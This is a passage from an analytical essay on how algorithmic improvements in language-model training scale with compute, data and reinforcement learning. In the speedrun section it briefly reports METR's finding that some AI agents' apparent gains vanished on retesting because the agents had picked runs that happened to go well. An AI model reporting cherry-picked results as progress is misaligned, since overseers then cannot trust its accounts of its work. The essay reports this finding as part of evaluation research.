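FlashAttention is a real improvement that a measure of compute can miss. It performs the same attention calculation but moves less data between the chip's fast and slow memory. In the first version of the experiments, it cut training time from 330 to 250 minutes, yet the paper reported a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.71x to 0.81x, which would mean it made training less efficient.

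The researchers had multiplied the number of training steps by the share of the chip's capacity in use, which rose from 11.3 to 15 per cent, but they did not allow for the shorter running time. The share in use multiplied by the running time was almost the same in both runs, so the gain in FLOP should have been about 1x, or almost none. The benefit was that the run finished a quarter sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that improvements of this kind also have a limit, since a chip can't use more than 100 per cent of its capacity.

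### Stability in large runs

Some changes matter mainly because they keep training from failing. If the loss shoots up and doesn't recover, the developer has to restart training from an earlier saved copy of the model, often with different settings. Gundlach and colleagues list learning-rate schedules and RMSNorm (a simpler form of layer normalization) among the changes that saved little compute in their tests but make training noticeably more reliable.

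A hypothetical example shows why small experiments can miss this. Suppose a training method fails on average once in every million steps, and the developer has to start again from the beginning each time. An experiment of 10,000 steps has a 1 per cent chance of failing, so a change that prevents these failures saves only about 0.5 per cent of the compute on average. A run of a million steps has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once, and the same change reduces the average compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. For three million steps, the factor is about 6. Restarting from a saved copy of the model wastes much less compute, but the benefit of preventing failures still grows with the length of the run.

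Width can cause instability too. Qiu and colleagues found that, without their adjustments, learning rates that worked in narrow models made training unstable in wider ones. A developer can lower the learning rate, but the model then learns less from each step. A method that keeps training stable at the higher rate would save compute in the wide model, but perhaps not in the narrow one.

If an old method can't complete a large run, the new method's compute-equivalent gain at that scale is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues found equal slopes for small architectural changes in runs that finished, on models with at most 29 million parameters. This is good evidence that the changes save about the same proportion of compute across small models. But we can't tell from it how many of the changes a developer would need to complete a run a million times larger.

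## Do better data and reinforcement learning help small models as much as large ones?

The experiments on architectures and optimizers usually train the old and new methods on the same text and stop at the end of pretraining. They therefore leave out improvements to the text and to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, both of which developers have worked hard on. Filtering the text probably saves a larger share of compute in small runs than in large ones, whereas reinforcement learning tends to work better on large models.

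### Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025

In September 2026, researchers published a small experiment comparing the gains from better data with those from better model recipes (the architecture, optimizer and training settings). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text corpus. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

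The experimenters trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, varying model size at each to find the best split of compute between model size and training data. At about 3×10^18 FLOP, they ran all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus. Every run used the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. Loss on any one corpus would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

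| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years, at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Corpus | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Both | 1.57x | About 15x |

Data contributed about three times as much as the recipes. The experimenters concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But if the gains in compute multiplied, the total would be about 44x, but the yearly figure for both together compounds to only 15x. The two findings are compatible if a tenfold increase in compute adds more points at some score levels than at others. The grid had only one run per combination, so it provides little evidence about small interactions.

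*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) provides some outside support for independence. It compares a standard transformer with a modified one on two corpora, FineWeb and a version of FineWeb selected for educational content. The modified design raised the scaling exponent by about 5 per cent on both. Fitted curves suggest that, with this design, reaching GPT-3's benchmark scores takes about 1.5x to 1.6x less compute on the educational version than on FineWeb.

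A joint gain of 1.57x a year is far below the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experimenters suggest that their runs were too small to show many of the gains. Some changes in the newer recipes are meant to keep large runs stable, and the experiment left out better tokenizers and anything that helps with long passages. They suspect that work on models has mainly helped by making large runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in runs of 10^19 FLOP.

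The 3.7x is also less certain than its error bars imply, because the experimenters mainly tuned the learning rate and extrapolated it from five test settings. For OLMo-2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models. The scores are noisy too. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2 at the smaller budgets but fell behind at 10^19 FLOP, even though NeoX had the lower loss on educational web text.

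The 12.0x figure depends just as much on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES, a benchmark that hardly tests any of those subjects. A set of programming tests might well have reversed the order.

#### More text and cleaner text

Newer corpora are both larger and cleaner than OpenWebText, and these two advantages may change with scale in opposite directions. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^20 FLOP would have to go through it twice, and a run of 10^22 about twenty times. OpenWebText's small size would become a greater disadvantage as compute increased, so the gain from replacing it could grow over that range even if the part due to cleaner text shrank.

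### Can loss register better data?

A researcher had earlier argued, from experience of training language models rather than from measurements, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. On this view, the reason is almost entirely that Qwen3's training corpus is bigger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. The researcher proposed testing the argument by training an old and a new recipe on old and new data, and the September 2026 experiment came close to doing this. Its result supports the argument in the case of small models and easy benchmarks.

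The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues list come within a factor of ten of the 2024 estimate with no contribution from data. But their experiments can't measure the value of a better corpus, because they trained every model on one corpus and measured loss on similar text. The remaining gap therefore doesn't measure how much data contributed to capabilities. If a developer replaces ordinary web pages with worked solutions to mathematics problems, the model may become much better at mathematics without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

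Loss on fixed text can still reflect improvements in data, but only those that help a model predict that text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on differently filtered web text and measured their loss on three fixed collections. Filtering clearly lowered the loss at small budgets. They also cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that selecting text with a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

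### Why filtering may help small models more

Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most of these corpora, contains a lot of spam, broken text and repetition. DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways of choosing training text, produced a corpus called DCLM-Baseline that keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl. Mohri and colleagues put the size of DCLM-Baseline at 3.8 trillion tokens.

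A small model trained on raw text uses some of its few parameters to learn the patterns of junk, while a large model has room for both the junk and the useful text. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a linear model that has to learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. The unwanted tasks do no harm if the model has enough capacity for all the tasks, but otherwise the tasks compete for capacity and the error rises.

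Filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it sooner. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 3.8 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 190 billion parameters and a run of about 4×10^24 FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition brings sharply diminishing returns after about four passes, which would be enough for a run of about 7×10^25 FLOP. Many developers use much more text per parameter than the usual ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek's V4 model, a single pass is enough only for a run of about 10^23 FLOP.

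#### Raw text wins with enough compute

Mohri and colleagues randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for from less than one pass through the data to very many passes.

For the 15-million-parameter model, raw text seemed unlikely ever to match four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, raw text outperformed all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. Across all the runs, raw text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which may have made the test unfair, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens chosen in the same way. Raw text still performed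 better eventually.

They then deliberately added junk pages with the words in random order. These made the smallest model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, even when they outnumbered ordinary pages two to one. A shuffled page about France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so a large enough model can learn from it that the two words are related.

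A model that reads a false statement often enough, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, will learn it. But when Mohri and colleagues had a language model check pages related to exam questions in four subjects, more than ten times as many pages supported the right answer as contradicted it.

#### How much compute is enough?

The point at which raw text overtakes filtered text depends on how much raw text the developer has. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13 per cent of the crawl, after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens. With 2 billion tokens it took about three passes, and with 10 billion about ten. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb with the largest sample.

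Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP. They got similar answers by assuming 600 tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the crawl, but these assumptions imply very different training runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the first would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters on four. The crawl is also 24,000 times the size of the largest sample in the experiment, and 10^30 FLOP is about 2,000 times their estimate of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs so far. The extrapolation is reasonable evidence that the crossover lies well beyond current budgets, but not that it lies near 10^30 FLOP.

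Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in models that match images with captions. They compared training on a raw pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on a filtered set of the best 10 per cent. After 128 million examples, or about ten passes over the filtered pairs, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million examples, or about 35 passes over the filtered pairs, the model trained on the raw pool did better.

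The model in this comparison stayed the same size, so growing capacity can't explain the reversal. Goyal and colleagues attribute it to repetition, and treat an example's usefulness as decaying exponentially each time the model sees it again. They also found that the best filter loosened gradually as runs got longer, from keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent of pairs in the shortest runs to the top 40 per cent in the longest. However, developers of language models rarely go through their text more than a few times, so the 35-pass figure is a poor guide to when a language model would reach the same point.

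Filtering is therefore a real case of the shrinking gain shown in the invented examples at the start, but it would start to do harm only in very large training runs. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that its filter beat random sampling on eight tasks for Google's Gemma 3 models of various sizes, trained on 172 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck. A developer with a growing budget can also relax the filter step by step, which would avoid most of the harm that a fixed filter would do in a very large run.

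Artificial text is another way to get more out of a small corpus. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests briefly training a model on artificial sequences before training it on natural language. The extra stage helped a 336-million-parameter model when there were 50 million to 100 million tokens of natural text. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared under one method of setting the initial parameters but persisted under others. But at equal compute, the extra stage never did better than further passes over the natural text, so it gave no compute-equivalent gain at any scale tested. These results apply to simple artificial patterns, not to the worked solutions and rewritten web pages that companies now generate with large models.

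### A model has to succeed before it can learn from success

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), describes a widely used version called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If all 16 answers are wrong, their correctness scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from those scores.

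The model's starting success rate therefore determines how much of the compute is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 81 per cent |

In reinforcement learning, a model with a 10 per cent success rate gets something to learn from about fifty times as often as one with a 0.1 per cent rate. Larger models usually start with higher success rates, so the same reinforcement learning should help them more. Its benefit would then depend on pretraining compute. But a developer can also raise the starting rate by choosing easier problems or first training the model on worked examples.

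DeepSeek's experience fits both parts of this account. It first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Both started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the largest model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

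Yet DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Seven billion parameters were evidently enough for reinforcement learning to help that model. Its mathematical pretraining probably gave it a higher starting success rate than that of the general 7-billion-parameter model.

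*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of size and preparation more directly. One test applied reinforcement learning to several versions of Qwen3-1.7B, all with the same number of parameters. A version with suitable supervised training succeeded 14 per cent of the time at the start, and reinforcement learning then worked with both kinds of reward tested. Reinforcement learning failed completely on another version, whose supervised training had left its success rate near zero. Size alone therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning fails in small models.

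#### Learning from a larger model

A small model can also learn reasoning by distillation from a larger one. DeepSeek generated 800,000 training examples with R1, its main reasoning model, and used them to train smaller models without reinforcement learning. It also ran over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, so the two methods can be compared.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
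|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, distillation | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, distillation | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, a distilled model easily outperformed one trained directly with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that direct reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous compute and may still not match distillation.

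This comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, so it isn't at equal compute. A developer who had to train R1 first would save no compute. But once someone has trained it, other developers can pass much of the benefit on to small models. So a method that needs a large model to work can still help small ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach if given many attempts, whereas distillation adds new reasoning patterns from a teacher model. If so, the size and pretraining of the base model would limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. This claim is disputed. ProRL, a 2025 project, reports that longer reinforcement learning enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find solutions that its base model did not.

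### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how individual changes to reinforcement learning behave as its compute grows. They used more than 400,000 hours of time on graphics chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They describe the success rate R after compute C as an S-shaped curve:

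R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A change that only lowers C_mid saves the same proportion of compute at every score. Changing B makes the gain grow or shrink as a power of compute, as changing the scaling exponent does in pretraining. Raising the ceiling has a larger effect. Suppose an old and a new method both start at 30 per cent, have a B of 1 and reach half of their total improvement after 1,000 chip-hours, but the old method's ceiling is 50 per cent and the new one's is 60 per cent.

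| Compute with the new method | Success rate | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chip-hours | 40 per cent | 1,000 chip-hours | 2x |
| 1,000 chip-hours | 45 per cent | 3,000 chip-hours | 3x |
| 1,500 chip-hours | 48 per cent | 9,000 chip-hours | 6x |
| 2,000 chip-hours | 50 per cent | No amount is enough | Undefined |

An improvement that raises the ceiling is therefore always scale-dependent near the old ceiling, even if it looks modest in a short run.

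Khatri and colleagues found several such changes. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing one common training objective with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings, so researchers relying on a short experiment would have rejected them. Changing how the software averages the loss and rescales the rewards mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

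But the classification depends on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best choices, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Most reversals barely changed the ceiling and only slowed training. Even the higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other changes were in place, though it still helped a larger MoE model. As with the changes to the transformer, the value of one improvement depends on which others the developer already has.

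All of these comparisons use a fixed base model, so "scale" refers to the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A change that raises the ceiling helps more when the same model is trained for longer, but we can't infer from this whether it would also help a larger model more.

### Larger models learn more from the same training

Khatri and colleagues ran their full recipe on a bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts and 17 billion active parameters. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. That comparison excludes the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model, and two models with different architectures aren't enough to establish a trend with scale.

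Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Within each model, the share of wrong answers fell roughly as a power law in training compute, and the exponent k grew with the number of parameters N:

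k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here K_max is the exponent's upper limit and N₀ is the model size at which the exponent reaches half that limit. By this formula, doubling the size of a tiny model nearly doubles the exponent, but doubling a model of size 9N₀ raises it by only about 5 per cent. In the experiments, the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. At low compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

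The levelling off may partly reflect the choice of problems. Tan and colleagues ordered the problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them, and the set may have been too hard for the smallest models and easier for the largest. Harder problems might move the point where the curve flattens.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found the same pattern over a smaller range of sizes, comparing tool-using models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger models learned faster and more steadily and finished with higher success rates, and the gap widened during training. When the only reward was for completing the whole task, the smallest model made little clear progress early on while the largest improved quickly, as one would expect if the smallest rarely completed the task.

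These results support Forethought's belief, which it describes as uncertain, that reinforcement learning helps large models more. They don't show how the compute-equivalent gain changes with total training compute. To measure that, researchers would have to train base models of several sizes, with and without reinforcement learning, and work out how much extra pretraining would produce the same improvement. It is also unclear whether the advantage of large models keeps growing, since the widest study found that it levels off.

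Another obstacle, according to Forethought, is that researchers have no agreed way to measure improvement on tasks unlike those in training, where much of the value of reinforcement learning probably lies. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised scores on other mathematics tests but did little for programming and science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A gain measured on mathematics alone could therefore grow with scale while the gain on some other tasks shrank.

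## How much compute does it take to find an improvement and confirm that it works?

The original transformer, whose experiments used 4×10^19 FLOP, is one of 36 pretraining innovations in a catalogue compiled by Barnett. The catalogue covers methods that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open models of 2024, used or cited as inspiration. Barnett estimated each method's compute by adding up the training runs in its original paper. He also recorded the hardware capacity, which is the combined peak speed of the chips the researchers used. The table gives it as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

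| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9×10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 FLOP | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training over many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2×10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM (trains with 8-bit numbers) | 2023 | 1.1×10^23 FLOP | 16 |
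| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2×10^23 FLOP | Not reported |

Developing ZeRO took many chips but almost no compute. It gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so a few training steps were enough to check that it worked and saved memory. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute.

Among the other 27, the compute used for experiments grew about 2.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9x to 3.4x. Hardware capacity grew about 2.1x a year. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

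Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### The newest innovations used the most compute

GPT-2 took very roughly 2×10^21 FLOP to train. A compute limit at that level would have affected the old and new innovations in the catalogue very differently.

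| Period | Innovations | Within 2×10^21 FLOP | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The limit would have excluded none of the 2014–2018 innovations and all of the 2024 ones. The "about half" figure is therefore an average over a decade in which experiments grew much larger, and it is a poor guide to the effect of the same limit today.

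The hardware result has a similar problem. Thirteen entries have no hardware figure. Twelve of those date from 2022 or later and used at least 2.8×10^21 FLOP each. Of the 23 entries with a figure, nine used clearly more than eight H100s. Seven of the catalogued innovations used more than 10^23 FLOP, the amount eight H100s would do in about a year at 40 per cent of peak speed.

Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation with non-negligible compute will use 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. The compute projection doesn't look extreme. The median for the 2024 entries was about 1.2×10^23 FLOP, so reaching 10^24 by 2028 would take growth of only 1.7x a year.

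But these figures measure the compute researchers used, which can be far more than they needed. Tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer across chips, gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, yet its inventors used 7×10^22 FLOP because they also trained large models with it. As chips became more plentiful, researchers may have run bigger experiments just because they could. The growth in these figures therefore doesn't prove that new ideas have become harder to find without large runs.

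### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett points out that the catalogue omits failed experiments and early exploration, which papers rarely report. The NanoGPT speedrun contest gives some idea of how much compute this work could use. Contestants try to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as efficiently as possible. In one track, they may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the method that needs the fewest training steps wins.

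In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the search used about 2×10^22 FLOP, while a single run used about 2×10^18. Counting only the winning run would therefore understate the compute used in the search by a factor of about 10,000.

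That is an extreme case. Papers usually report more than one run, and Prime Intellect had idle chips to use up and describes its own set-up as rough. The agents were also unable to make any of their more original ideas work, and they relied on methods that human contestants had published. (A later leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists a best result of 2,726 steps.)

Even at this scale, confirming a small gain takes repeated runs. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had agents work on the version of the speedrun that counts training time. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. Agents based on two of the older models appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final methods, because the agents had picked runs that happened to go well.

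The catalogue also leaves out much of the later work needed to confirm that a method holds up in larger models. This work can take more compute than the original experiments. For fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply missing text between two passages, the original experiments used 6.6×10^22 FLOP, while DeepSeek's own test of the method, which Barnett lists separately, used 8.6×10^22. METR thinks researchers may need to spend millions of dollars on compute before they can accurately measure the benefit of pretraining methods meant for the largest models.

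Companies that don't publish their methods are also missing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) examine spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. At all three, the final runs that produced named models accounted for a small share of spending on research and development compute. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial data, and training models the companies never released. Epoch AI notes that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. These accounts suggest that published experiments are a small part of what a leading company runs, but they don't show how much of the rest was necessary.

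Barnett also counts every innovation equally although their gains differ enormously, which makes discovery seem to have needed more compute than it did. In Gundlach and colleagues' account of progress to 2023, the transformer contributes over 70 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and its experiments used 2 per cent of a GPT-2-sized limit. The second-largest contribution, the corrected split between model size and data, took about 10^23 FLOP to establish, or 50 times the limit. Weighted by gain, most of the progress on their list would have been possible under the limit, but this depends almost entirely on the 2017 transformer paper.

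Researchers would also change how they work if compute were capped. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Developers with less compute than their rivals already have a reason to do this, as Epoch AI observes of many Chinese companies. How well researchers could adapt depends on how much they can learn about large models from small experiments.

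### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers make such predictions with a ladder of models, each larger than the last and trained on proportionately more text. They fit the scaling law to the results and extrapolate it to the model size they want. To predict a benchmark score, they can then fit a second, S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy.

A ladder of small models takes little compute because training compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million parameters, 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

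Each model on the ladder needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Searching for them in the largest model would take too much compute, so developers transfer them from smaller ones. They can define the settings so that the best values stay the same at every size, as the width adjustments for Muon were meant to do. Or they can find the best values at several smaller sizes, fit a trend to them, and extrapolate it to the largest model.

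These methods can predict the loss of a known recipe very well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research (2026)* cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It warns, however, that small experiments alone can't show whether their predictions will hold in a larger model, so confirming them requires a larger run.

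#### Small models need more tuning

Researchers had come to distrust scaling laws fitted to very small models, but Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that the main problem was poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they couldn't find a reliable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

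Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well for them. In a random search, about 8 per cent of combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A limit on compute would therefore push researchers towards smaller models, which need more careful tuning, though each attempt would use much less compute.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on whether a transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each part of a layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained over 1,500 models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. By their figures, this took about as much compute as five training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. If every model was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the total was about 6×10^20 FLOP, well within a GPT-2-sized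 limit.

Normalizing first did better over the tested range and was easier to tune, which agrees with current practice. But when the lines were extended beyond that range, the better design depended on the irreducible loss. Normalizing first stayed ahead if the irreducible loss was assumed to be the same for both designs, but normalizing afterwards seemed to win eventually if it was fitted separately for each. It is hard to estimate the irreducible loss from small runs because their losses are still far above it, and repeated fits to different samples gave very different values.

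So the researchers relied partly on judgement to reach the accepted answer, which they already knew. Their experiment is good evidence that a limited budget can support a careful comparison, but weaker evidence that the same method could settle an open question.

### How often do small runs choose correctly?

A developer choosing between two methods only needs to predict which will do better, not the exact loss of either. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two training corpora will do better in a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora. They compared every pair of corpora on ten benchmarks and checked whether the corpus that did better in a small model also did better in the largest one.

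Tests on models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of pairs, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Each small model took only about 2 per cent of the compute of a large one. That is good accuracy for so little compute, but with one choice in five wrong, errors accumulate when a developer makes many choices in a row. The jump in scale was also modest. A researcher limited to 10^21 FLOP who wanted to know what would work at 10^25 would have to extrapolate over a factor of 10,000 in compute, and nobody has measured how often small-model tests identify the better option across a gap that large.

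Reliability varied widely between benchmarks. Small models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute gave useful predictions for an easy science test, while even large models were little help for one reading test. Measuring the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, helped a lot. On two programming benchmarks where small models almost always score zero, this change raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to about 80 per cent. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

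Comparing corpora at one model size can't show whether one will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a trend line through several sizes, but none gave better choices than the single-size comparison for the same compute. Many of the trend lines crossed, but they could not easily tell real crossings from noise, because repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model could differ by a couple of percentage points. They also set the hyperparameters by rule instead of searching for them at each size, and Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that this could have hidden some of the differences in slope.

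#### Architectural changes often fail to transfer

The results for architectures are less encouraging. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent, 2026) tested 20 transformer modifications proposed since 2021. Each modified model had 1.2 billion parameters and used the same data, compute and training recipe as an unmodified one. Only two modifications produced statistically significant gains after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those did not train stably at 3 billion parameters.

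Some of the 20 changes may be better than they looked, because a change that needs its own learning rate would do badly under the shared recipe. But the result fits a 2021 study that found the same for most of the more than 40 earlier changes it tested. *Parameter Golf (2026)*, a study of entries to a contest in training small models, also found that most architectural changes look promising alone but add little to a model that is already well designed.

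Loss could also be misleading. Two of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested gave a loss within 2 to 3 per cent of the ordinary model's but lowered benchmark scores by 6 to 16 points. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same abilities, and this held in their own comparison. Some drop in scores would be expected, because a 2 to 3 per cent difference in loss can represent a lot of compute, but a drop of 16 points suggests that the assumption doesn't hold for every design.

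### Do speedrun records carry over to larger models?

The speedrun provides a longer history of small-scale research. METR (2026) examined 77 successive records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these contributors cut training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to less than 90 seconds, a 31-fold improvement.

Much of the contest's speedup came from ideas developed elsewhere. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and ideas they adapted made it 3 times faster, while ideas invented for the contest made it only 1.6 times faster. The contest shows that small models can benefit from methods developed in other settings, but it is weaker evidence that small models are enough to discover those methods.

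The Muon optimizer is the clearest case of a speedrun invention that carried over to much larger models. It first appeared in the third record, and developers later used it to train models including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Before that, it needed changes and large test runs. Studies disagree about whether its advantage shrinks with scale.

The changes behind the speedrun records, taken together, also work in at least somewhat larger models. Published training curves show similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. Willison (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said many of the improvements in nanochat, his low-cost replication of GPT-2, came from the speedrun. In a separate project, Karpathy had an AI agent run 700 experiments on a small model in two days. The agent found 20 useful changes, which made a larger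 but still fairly small model train 11 per cent faster, according to Fortune (2026).

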